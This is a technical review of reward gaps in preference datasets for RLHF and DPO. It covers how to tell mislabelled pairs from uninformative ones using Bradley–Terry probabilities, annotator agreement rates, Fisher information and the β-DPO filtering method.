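# Extreme reward gaps in preference data: telling label errors from uninformative pairs

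## Preference pairs, reward scores and reward gaps

Developers train chat models partly on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, and an annotator labels the better one chosen and the other rejected. Training then shifts the model towards the sort of response that annotators choose. The original form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some labels are wrong, and the model learns almost nothing from some of the correct ones. A hundred thousand pairs are too many to reread, so researchers have looked for a number that would flag both kinds of pair. The usual candidate is the reward gap, the score that some model gives the chosen response minus the score it gives the rejected one.

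In one pair from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, the user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one." The rejected response advises splitting the material into smaller parts, setting aside time each day, avoiding distractions and staying well rested. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, scored this pair with ten models and got an average gap of −5.86, with a standard deviation of only 0.75 between the models. They present it as an example of an incorrect label, which seems right. In another of their examples, the user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running interests the user, the rejected one asks what kind of program, and the average gap is 0.0027. In a third, the user requests a singer's home address. The chosen response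 refuses, the rejected one supplies an address, and the gap is +9.16.

### From labels to rewards

A reward model is a language model with a modified last layer, so that it returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Annotators never supply such numbers. They supply choices, and the bridge between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

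$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma(M), \qquad M = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 corresponds to an even chance, a gap of 2 to about 88%, and the −5.86 of the test-study pair to about 0.3%. These percentages predict people's choices, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested such predictions in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models predicted choice rates very well when the data covered only helpfulness, and were slightly under-confident when it mixed helpfulness with harmlessness.

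Training a reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset. The loss on a pair is close to zero when $M$ is large and positive, and it grows as $M$ falls below zero. A reinforcement learning algorithm then tunes the language model to write responses with a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed starting point, the reference model.

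Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the penalised problem. If $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the best possible language model for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

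where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for a language model $\pi_\theta$ in training:

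$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x) \quad \text{for } i = w, l.$$

Direct preference optimization uses the same loss as the reward model but computes the gap from the language model's own probabilities. Practitioners adopted it because, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it is much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

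### Explicit and implicit gaps

Each of the two losses gives a way to measure the reward gap. An explicit gap comes from a separate reward model. An implicit gap is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which is $\beta$ times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response and how much it has raised that of the rejected one. Papers also call the gap "reward discrepancy", "reward margin" or "preference strength". Here, "scorer" means whichever model supplies the rewards. The gap $M$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, so it is positive when the scorer's ranking matches the label and negative when the ranking is reversed.

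DPO normally starts with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every pair's implicit gap is initially zero. Any later gap comes from training, possibly on that same pair, in which case training has already pushed the gap towards agreement with the pair's label. An explicit gap has the same problem if the reward model was trained on the pairs it scores. Held-out scoring, which uses a model that never trained on the pair, avoids this problem.

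Reward gaps from different scorers are also not on the same scale. For a given pair of models, doubling $\beta$ doubles the implicit reward gap, so a cut-off of −5 that works for one scorer may be meaningless for another.

### The two-tailed reading

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to plot the implicit reward gaps of Anthropic's training pairs, and found long tails on both sides. They suggested that the model probably has little left to learn from pairs with a very positive gap, and that pairs with a very negative gap may be labelling errors.

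Wu and colleagues class both groups as outliers, and their training method samples fewer pairs from either tail. They write only that the negative cases "hint at potential labeling errors". That caution is warranted, because their argument at that point is based on the shape of a distribution, and they don't report rereading any pairs from either end. They also had explicit reward gaps from two public reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, but used them to guide training and not to check labels.

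### What one label can hide

A negative gap means that an annotator and a scorer disagree. It does not show which is wrong, or whether either is. At least four different situations can cause it.

The annotator may have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, misreading the prompt or rushing. The test-study pair looks like an example. The annotator would withdraw such a label on careful review, and we use "label error" below only for labels of this kind.

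The pair may be a close call. If the two responses about the running routine are about equally good and a second annotator could easily choose the other, the label isn't a mistake. A good scorer will give such a pair a reward gap near zero, though an erratic one may give it a gap some distance from zero in either direction.

People also differ in what they value. Bai and colleagues let their crowd workers define "helpful" and "harmful" largely by intuition, and the two aims conflict whenever a user asks for something dangerous. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly for one quality, the models did much worse than chance on comparisons about the other. Someone who scored harmlessness data with a helpfulness-only model would therefore find many negative gaps on pairs that the annotators had labeled as they intended.

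Finally, the scorer can be wrong. Bai and colleagues give an example, handwritten by Anthropic researchers, about how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The worse response is a fluent explanation with several errors, such as a total of 270 electors (the total is 538; 270 is the majority). Their reward models scored the fluent answer far higher, which produced a large negative gap even though the label was correct. In the other confident failures on the same test set, the reward models also preferred a polished but misleading response to an honest but unhelpful one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the human-written text fell outside the reward models' training distribution. If so, such cases should be rarer among ordinary model-written pairs.

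A search of the wrong-direction tail will also tend to miss mistakes that annotators make consistently. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to check facts, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. A reward model trained on those choices will tend to score such responses higher, so the mislabeled pairs should have positive gaps.

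### How often annotators agree

Agreement rates were the first reason to expect label errors. Two figures recur in this literature, and Wang and colleagues cite both. The lower one is from Bai and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They had not selected workers for agreement, and the comparison covered only about 320 test pairs. They suspected these pairs were a poor sample because their reward model also did several points worse on them. The higher figure is from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT. It reported that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. For a separate group of labellers, who had passed no screening test, the rate was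 77.3 ± 1.3%.

Both numbers date from 2022 and describe particular teams doing particular tasks, so they may not hold for other projects. Agreement was lower in earlier work. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers and labellers in one early OpenAI project agreed 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task, on four-way choices where chance gives 25%. Disagreement persists in later work. *HREF* (2024), an evaluation of instruction following, used only annotators who got at least nine of ten easy comparisons right, and average agreement across its eleven task categories was still 67.0%.

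The same agreement rate can result from very different error rates. Suppose every pair had one right answer and each labeller independently missed it with probability $e$. Two labellers would agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so the OpenAI figure of 72.6% would imply that $e$ is about 16%. Now suppose instead that labellers make no errors, but on some pairs the responses are so close that each labeller flips a coin. Two labellers would also agree 72.6% of the time if about 55% of the pairs were this close.

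The best evidence on the mixture comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of summaries. Its researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons together, so discussion can resolve much of the disagreement. That could be because one of them had missed something or because colleagues persuade each other on close calls, and we can't tell which from this figure. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the noise to difficult and subjective comparisons. They also tried leaving out low-confidence labels and the workers with poorer agreement, but reward-model accuracy generally fell, so noisy labels were still useful in that dataset.

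Noise at this level also makes negative gaps common. $M$ is negative exactly when the rejected response gets the higher score. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, so more than a quarter of those pairs had a negative gap. Among these negative gaps, the two-tailed reading concerns only the most extreme.

### Datasets and measures

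Most experiments in this field use one or more of three datasets. One is Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless"), which Bai and colleagues collected. Crowd workers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked one. In roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, they picked the more helpful reply. In roughly 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Wu and colleagues describe the dataset as about 170,000 dialogues. Workers could state how strong their preference was, and Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences, which should have removed some of the close calls before anyone computed a reward gap.

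The Reddit TL;DR dataset, from Stiennon and colleagues, contains 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, usually with one label each. On the pairs that several people had labelled, a single label agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, compared with 77% for the majority of three labels.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* without human annotators. They gathered 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This yields 340,025 pairs. Users commonly average the four scores, as *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) does, and label the response with the higher average as chosen. The label is therefore the sign of the difference between two GPT-4 averages. When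 another scorer gives such a pair a strongly negative gap, two models disagree, so it makes little sense to ask whether the annotator would withdraw the label on review.

To find out whether a change to the data helped, researchers train a language model on the changed data and compare the outputs. The most common measure is a win rate with a language model as judge. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 compares a response from the trained model with the chosen response from the dataset's test set, shown in random order, and picks the more helpful one (for summaries, the one that better covers the important points). A win rate of 50% means the model does as well as the chosen responses. Because these also include label errors, some of them are easy to beat, as a response like "That's a tough one" would be.

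AlpacaEval 2 replaces that baseline with a strong model, GPT-4 Turbo, which also serves as the judge. The evaluated model answers 805 fixed instructions, and its win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring its responses to the baseline's. The judge favors longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be detailed. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model is being evaluated, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. With this correction, the same change of prompt moves the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking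 based on human votes, rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The judge's other preferences still affect the score. These may matter for a model trained on UltraFeedback, because that dataset's labels came from a model closely related to the judge.

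## What the Bradley–Terry model predicts at each extreme

Wu and colleagues interpret the two tails from the shape of a histogram. The Bradley–Terry model allows more precise predictions. From the reward gap alone, we can calculate how strongly a pair affects a model in training, how much its label reveals about the reward, and how likely the label is to be wrong when a reliable scorer contradicts it.

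### How hard each pair pulls

The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(M)$, and its derivative with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{d}{dM}\big[-\log\sigma(M)\big] = -\frac{\sigma(M)\,\sigma(-M)}{\sigma(M)} = -\sigma(-M).$$

By the chain rule, each pair pushes the parameters in the direction that widens its gap, with a weight of $\sigma(-M)$. This weight is the probability that the model in training currently gives to the opposite label. DPO uses the same weight, multiplied by a factor of $\beta$ that all pairs share.

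| Reward gap $M$ | Probability of the recorded label, $\sigma(M)$ | Gradient weight, $\sigma(-M)$ | Information, $\sigma(M)\sigma(-M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| +2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| +4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| +6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A pair with a gap of +4 has less than 4% of the weight of a pair with a gap of zero, so it nearly drops out of training without anyone filtering it. A mislabelled pair with a gap of −4 has 98% of the largest possible weight, about 55 times the weight of the pair at +4. Keeping correct pairs with large positive gaps therefore mostly wastes computing time, while keeping label errors with large negative gaps pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

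In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this weighting aggressive because the weight grows as the model's ranking contradicts the label more strongly, and they propose a loss that damps it. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the same criticism and adds that, without such damping, the only protection is the quality of the reference model.

However, the $M$ in the weight is the current gap under the model being trained, and an outside scorer may give the same pair a very different gap. DPO starts every pair at a gap of zero, so each begins with a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. A mislabelled pair that a separate reward model scores at −5 therefore starts with the same weight as any other pair. Its weight rises only if the other pairs teach the model the opposite preference, and it can fall again if the model sees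 the pair often enough to memorise the wrong label.

A pair in the right-direction tail, such as one that an outside scorer puts at +5, also starts with a weight of one half. It may help the model learn the preference that later makes the pair redundant. Deleting the pair before training, rather than letting its weight fade as the model learns, would remove any such contribution.

The weight is one half at $M=0$ and rises towards 1 as the gap becomes more negative. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, give the same limit of 1, but they argue for training on pairs with small gaps because the weight reaches its maximum of one half at $M=0$. This is true only when no gap is below zero. They make the argument for well-aligned data, which meets that condition, and set negative gaps aside as undesirable. However, their selection rule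 ranks pairs by the signed gap and takes the lowest first, so on real data it would start with the most negative gaps, where the label errors should be.

### How much a comparison reveals

The gradient weight depends on the label, but someone choosing pairs to send to annotators has to judge a comparison before the label exists. Statisticians use Fisher information for this, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter. For the reward gap $M$, it equals the second derivative of the loss, $\sigma(M)\sigma(-M)$, which is the same whichever response the annotator picks. This is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $\sigma(M)$. It is 0.25 at a gap of zero and about 0.018 at a gap of 4 in either direction, so about 14 comparisons at a gap of 4 provide as much information about the gap as one comparison at a gap of zero.

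Work on active reward modelling, which tries to learn a reward from as few labels as possible, uses this quantity directly. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the reward as a linear function of features, $r = w^\top \phi(x,y)$, where the features come from the last hidden layer of the reward model. If $\delta$ is the difference between the features of the two responses, the information in a set of comparisons is

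$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i \delta_i \delta_i^\top \, \sigma(M_i)\,\sigma(-M_i).$$

They compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The formula also depends on $\delta$. Two nearly identical responses have a gap close to zero and the maximum variance of 0.25, but their $\delta$ is also close to zero, so comparing them reveals almost nothing.

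The two factors tend to move in opposite directions, because responses with very different features tend to have different rewards. The conflict is sharpest along the direction in which the reward changes. There $\delta$ grows in proportion to $M$, so the information is proportional to $M^2\sigma(M)\sigma(-M)$. That product is zero at a gap of zero, peaks at a gap of about 2.4, and is still 64% of its peak at a gap of 4. A pair with a gap of 4 is better for learning how strongly a feature matters than a pair with a gap of 1. The fall from 0.25 to 0.018 therefore overstates how uninformative a fairly large gap is, although the product is down to 20% of its peak by a gap of 6.

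Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on prompts from Anthropic HH with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. A strong reward model provided both the preference labels and the true ranking used for evaluation. One rule chose the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, and another chose those with the largest predicted gaps. Both did worse than rules that maximised the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, which balances variance against feature differences. The determinant rules were also more stable between runs than the others. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this approach as a principled replacement for rules of thumb. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a related Bayesian method that picks the comparison whose label has the highest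 mutual information with the reward model's parameters.

Large gaps are also hard to measure accurately, because the sigmoid is flat at its ends. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated choice probability divided by $\sigma(M)\sigma(-M)$. An error of one percentage point in the probability shifts the reward by 0.04 when the gap is zero and by 0.57 when the gap is 4. In the worst case, the number of comparisons that earlier methods need grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. They give the example of wasting comparisons by pairing a model's new response with one from a much weaker model. The new response wins nearly every time, even when it is mediocre, so the label does little to help improve it. Their method regularly replaces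 the model that writes the opposing response, which keeps the gaps moderate.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that a small change in one extreme probability can greatly change another prediction. Take three options, A, B and C. Two models agree that C beats B with probability 0.02. One gives A a probability of 0.9801 of beating C and the other 0.9999, each about 1% away from the 0.99 in the data. The first model then gives A an about even chance of beating B, while the second gives A a probability of 0.995 by their formula, although they print 0.96. The reward gap between A and C is 3.9 in the first model and 9.2 in the second. The labels barely distinguish these values, so whether the pair exceeds a cut-off between them depends largely on how the particular scorer extrapolated.

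### Why information is not the same as benefit

Fisher information measures how well the labels determine the reward's parameters, but training aims to produce a language model that writes better responses. An accurate estimate of a parameter doesn't help with that if the parameter hardly affects which responses the model writes. Some errors in the reward also do far more harm than others, and an error about two responses that the finished model will never write does none.

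In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish the loss on preference pairs from the quantity developers want to maximise, which is the true reward of the model's responses minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Ordinary sampling of pairs does not make the gradients of the two agree. In their scheme, some pairs consist of two ordinary responses from the current model. In the others, one response comes from a version of the model shifted towards what its implicit reward favours, and the other from a version shifted away from it. They prove that the two gradients then point the same way, up to a second-order error, and that the remaining uncertainty about the parameters is smallest in the directions where the true objective is most sensitive.

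Their experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic HH, with a reward model providing both the labels and the final evaluation. When new pairs were collected in rounds, their scheme scored −12.30 on the true objective, against −13.68 for ordinary sampling. Another baseline drew eight responses and chose the pair with the widest gap in implicit reward for labeling. By the information formula, many of these pairs should have carried little information, yet the baseline scored −13.37, better than ordinary sampling. It also beat ordinary sampling when the model received new pairs at every step (−6.77 against −7.11). In image generation, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise reports that DPO training is faster and gives better results on the widest-gap pairs than on the narrowest.

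### The chance that a label was flipped

For the wrong-direction tail, the Bradley–Terry model gives an explicit probability of error. Suppose a trusted scorer's gaps correctly predict how careful annotators choose. An annotator makes such a choice, and then a misclick or a misreading flips the label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the size of the gap. A label can contradict the scorer in two ways. The annotator may have preferred the response with the higher score and flipped the label by accident, which has probability $\varepsilon\,\sigma(|M|)$. Or the annotator may really have preferred the response with the lower score and recorded that correctly, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-|M|)$. By Bayes' rule,

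$$P(\text{flipped} \mid \text{label contradicts scorer}) = \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma(|M|)}{\varepsilon\,\sigma(|M|) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-|M|)}.$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the probability that a contradicting label is an error is 23% at $M=-1$, 69% at $M=-3$ and 94% at $M=-5$. So at $M=-1$, annotators meant about three-quarters of the contradicting labels, most of which were close calls. For the test-study pair, which has a gap of −5.86, the probability is about 97%, assuming the scale of that gap is accurate.

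The odds of a flip are $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{|M|}$. Each extra unit of gap multiplies these odds by about 2.7, and a flip becomes more likely than not once $|M|$ exceeds $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. That threshold is 2.2 for a flip rate of 10%, 2.9 for 5% and 4.6 for 1%. The chance of a flip at a given gap therefore depends on the dataset's flip rate. At $M=-5$, the chance is 97% if annotators flip 20% of their labels and 60% if they flip 1%.

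*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a similar formula to compute the probability that a rater followed the Bradley–Terry model on a given comparison rather than choosing at random. A random choice is wrong half the time, so choosing at random on 20% of pairs amounts to a flip rate of 10%.

The constant flip rate at every gap matters a great deal. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also considers annotators whose choices follow $\sigma(\theta M)$, where $\theta=1$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and $\theta=0$ is random labelling. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a similar model, with negative values for annotators who systematically reverse their answers, and another in which each annotator has a fixed probability of reporting the correct label. At a gap of 10, an annotator with $\theta=0.5$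 picks the worse response 0.7% of the time, while one who flips a tenth of all labels does so 10% of the time. Misclicks and misreadings would therefore put errors in the far tail, where a weak ability to judge quality would produce almost none.

### When the scorer is wrong

No scorer deserves complete trust, and at large gaps its failures soon matter more than the remaining Bradley–Terry noise. Ignore that noise, and suppose that the scorer reverses a fraction $s$ of the pairs to which it gives large gaps, independently of the annotators' flips. The label and the scorer then contradict each other when exactly one of them is wrong, and the chance that it is the label is

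$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-s)}{\varepsilon(1-s) + (1-\varepsilon)s}.$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the probability that a pair with a large negative gap has a flipped label is about 68% if the scorer reverses 5% of large gaps, 50% if it reverses 10%, and 31% if it reverses 20%. These figures ignore the Bradley–Terry noise, and including it lowers the first to about 65% at a gap of −5. Without the noise, the probability does not depend on the size of the gap, so moving the cut-off from −5 to −10 helps only if the scorer is more reliable at larger gaps. The probability depends on the flip rate and the scorer's reversal rate, and neither can be read from a histogram of gaps.

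In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) estimated the flip rate for a real scorer that fails often. The scorer was a hand-written formula for the flatness of a crystal's energy bands, and the annotators were researchers who compared plots of the bands. In the training data, 21% of the votes contradicted the formula, but they estimate that only about 5% of the labels were flipped. Even if every flipped label contradicted the formula, flips would explain only about a quarter of the contradictions.

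A separate set of 200 comparisons, each judged by ten experts, supports this. If the formula had been correct and the experts had made independent mistakes, any two of them would have disagreed at a predictable rate. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than that. The experts shared a criterion that the formula lacked, because the formula ignored bands that were flat over only part of the plot. A formula for crystals is cruder than a modern reward model, so the proportions may not carry over. But changing those labels to match the formula would have erased the judgement that the researchers had collected.

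To estimate the flip rate, Okabe and colleagues model the probability of a recorded label as

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p,$$

where $p=\sigma(M)$ is the probability without flips. They use held-out scoring, fitting the reward on four-fifths of the comparisons and estimating $\varepsilon$ on the rest, since an estimate from the training comparisons comes out too low. They also re-estimate the scale of the gaps on the held-out comparisons, since a gap of −5 supports the calculation above only if it really corresponds to odds of 148 to 1.

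Liang and colleagues reach the same expression by proving that the best model under the DPO loss, trained on labels with random flips, predicts $q$ rather than $p$. The distortion is greatest for the clearest preferences. With a flip rate of 10%, a true gap of 4 shrinks to about 2.0, and no gap can exceed 2.2, however obvious the better response is. A scorer that returns gaps of −5 must therefore be overconfident, unless its training labels were much cleaner than this. Putting overconfident gaps into the flip formula will exaggerate the chance of a label error.

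### Large margins and scorer accuracy

How often a scorer puts two responses in the wrong order is the subject of a theorem by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. Their starting point is simple. If the true gap on a pair is $M^*$ and the scorer's estimate is off by less than $|M^*|$, the estimate has the right sign. A large gap therefore leaves more room for error. They then bound the accuracy of a reward model fitted to Bradley–Terry data. With high probability,

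$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|M^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2 \lambda}\right],$$

where $D$ is a constant and $C$ reflects the flexibility of the model class and shrinks as the training data grow. The quantity $\lambda$, which they call connectivity, measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter on the test responses. It is low when two candidate scorers can disagree about the test responses and yet give nearly the same gaps on the training pairs.

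The margin in this bound is the true gap on test pairs. It is a property of the reward the model has to learn and doesn't measure whether a training pair with a large gap is worth keeping. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the reward values with evenly spaced ranks, which kept the order but widened the smallest gaps. Accuracy rose most when training data were scarce and on the pairs whose gaps had been smallest. In another simulation, they kept the reward fixed and varied the rejected responses. Extremely poor and extremely good rejected responses both lowered connectivity, and low connectivity was associated with low accuracy.

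The same split between margin and coverage appears in real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The model trained on Anthropic HH had an average margin of 10.8 and an accuracy of 74.0%. The model trained on SHP, a dataset of human preferences between Reddit answers, had a smaller margin of 8.8 but five times the connectivity and an accuracy of 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the largest margin and the highest accuracy, 82.2%, as expected when training and test pairs come from the same source.

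The theorem gives a tail filter less protection than it may seem to, because its underlying guarantee covers only the average squared error of the gap. If the scorer puts a pair at −5 when the chosen response is truly the better one, its error exceeds 5. With a mean squared error of 1, at most 4% of all pairs can have an error that large. But pairs with gaps beyond −5 may make up far less than 4% of a dataset, so every one of them could be a scorer error without violating the bound. Pukdee and colleagues also prove that when real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, training converges to the closest Bradley–Terry approximation. More data then won't make the predicted probabilities correct, and a flip calculation that uses them will carry the same error.

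### Why a precise filter can miss most wrong labels

A filter that checked only pairs with extreme reward gaps would leave most wrong labels in place, even with a perfect scorer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the chance that an annotator picks the better response as $\sigma(\beta\,|r_1-r_2|)$, where $\beta$ here is the annotator's ability. Under this model, mistakes are common when the two rewards are close and rare when they are far apart. As the spread of the rewards grows, the share of correct labels rises from 73% to 78% and then 84%.

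The middle figure, used here as an example, corresponds to normally distributed true gaps with a standard deviation of 2. In that case, annotators choose the worse response on 22% of pairs. About two-thirds of these wrong choices involve a gap smaller than 1, and only 1.5% involve a gap larger than 3. Many are close calls that an annotator might well stand by on review.

If 10% of all labels are also flipped by accident, a perfect scorer would agree with 72% of the resulting labels, close to the accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues measured for their reward models. The table shows the effect of deleting every pair whose gap falls below a cut-off.

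| Cut-off for deletion | Share of all pairs deleted | Share of deleted pairs with flipped labels | Share of all flipped labels deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M < 0$ | 28% | 28% | 78% |
| $M < -1$ | 12% | 44% | 54% |
| $M < -3$ | 1.6% | 81% | 13% |
| $M < -5$ | 0.13% | 97% | 1.2% |

With a cut-off of −3, about four in five of the labels the filter removes are flipped, but it leaves 87% of the flipped labels in the data. If every choice of the worse response counts as a wrong label, whatever the reason, the filter removes only 6% of the wrong labels. Moving the cut-off to zero removes most of the flips, but it also deletes more than a quarter of the dataset, and most of the deleted labels are ones the annotators intended. These figures assume a perfect scorer, which is the best case.

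Flips on close pairs are hard to find by any method that ranks pairs by their loss. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a model's predicted probabilities must be to those of a fully trained model to guarantee that a correct label has a lower loss than a flipped one. With a flip rate of 30% and preferences of 60 to 40, the predictions must be within 4 percentage points. By the same formula, with a flip rate of 10% and preferences of 98 to 2, they can be off by up to 38 points.

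## β-DPO and other methods that filter or reweight during training

In DPO, a pair's implicit gap changes as the model learns, so a training method can remeasure the gap at every step and adjust the pair's influence. β-DPO uses these measurements to vary β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model, from batch to batch, and to drop pairs whose gaps are unusual at that point in training. Wu and colleagues added the filter mainly to stop outliers from distorting the choice of β, and write that they are not trying to propose a better way of selecting data.

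Three later methods, Margin-Adaptive DPO, γ-PO and ξ-DPO, use reward gaps in a similar way but differ in which pairs they emphasize.

### Why one β may not suit all pairs

The value of β determines how much a model must change before a pair's gradient in DPO becomes small. At a reward gap of 4, the pair's gradient weight is 0.018. To reach that gap, the log-probability ratios of the two responses must differ by 40 if β is 0.1, but only by 8 if β is 0.5. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

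Wu and colleagues tested how the best β depends on the data. Their "low-gap" dataset was Anthropic HH as it stands, where the two responses tend to be similar. For the "high-gap" dataset, they kept the prompts and chosen responses but replaced each rejected response with one from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. They trained Pythia models on both. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, tabulate the win rates from this experiment:

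| Training data | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| High gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

The chosen responses are the same in both datasets, so the drop from 43% to 7% at β = 0.1 comes entirely from the new rejected responses. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The model may, for example, learn to tell which system wrote a response, which would widen the reward gaps without teaching it much about quality. No annotator compared the new pairs, so some of their labels may also be wrong.

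The experiment supports matching β to the data. It provides less evidence about the tails of Anthropic HH itself, because the high-gap pairs are artificial. The HH gaps that Wu and colleagues plotted come from training pairs. If the model had already trained on them, as seems likely, a strongly negative gap means the model failed to learn that pair's label. This is slightly stronger evidence of a label error than a negative gap before training, but a hard pair with a correct label could also have a strongly negative gap after training.

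### How β-DPO sets β and filters a batch

For each batch, normally 64 pairs, β-DPO computes every pair's implicit gap $M_i$ using a fixed $\beta_0$ of 0.1. It also keeps running estimates of the mean gap $M_0$ and the spread $s$:

$$M_0 \leftarrow 0.9\,M_0 + 0.1\,\overline{M}, \qquad s \leftarrow 0.9\,s + 0.1\,\mathrm{sd}(M),$$

where $\overline{M}$ and $\mathrm{sd}(M)$ are the mean and standard deviation within the current batch. With these settings, the estimates mostly reflect the last ten or so batches. Each pair then gets a weight from a normal curve centred on the running mean,

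$$p(M_i) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(M_i - M_0)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

and the method draws 80% of the batch at random, without replacement, favouring pairs with higher weights. Finally, it sets β for the batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\overline{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

A batch with unusually large gaps gets a larger β, which makes the updates more cautious. The factor α controls how strongly β responds to the gaps, and Wu and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.6 and 1.0.

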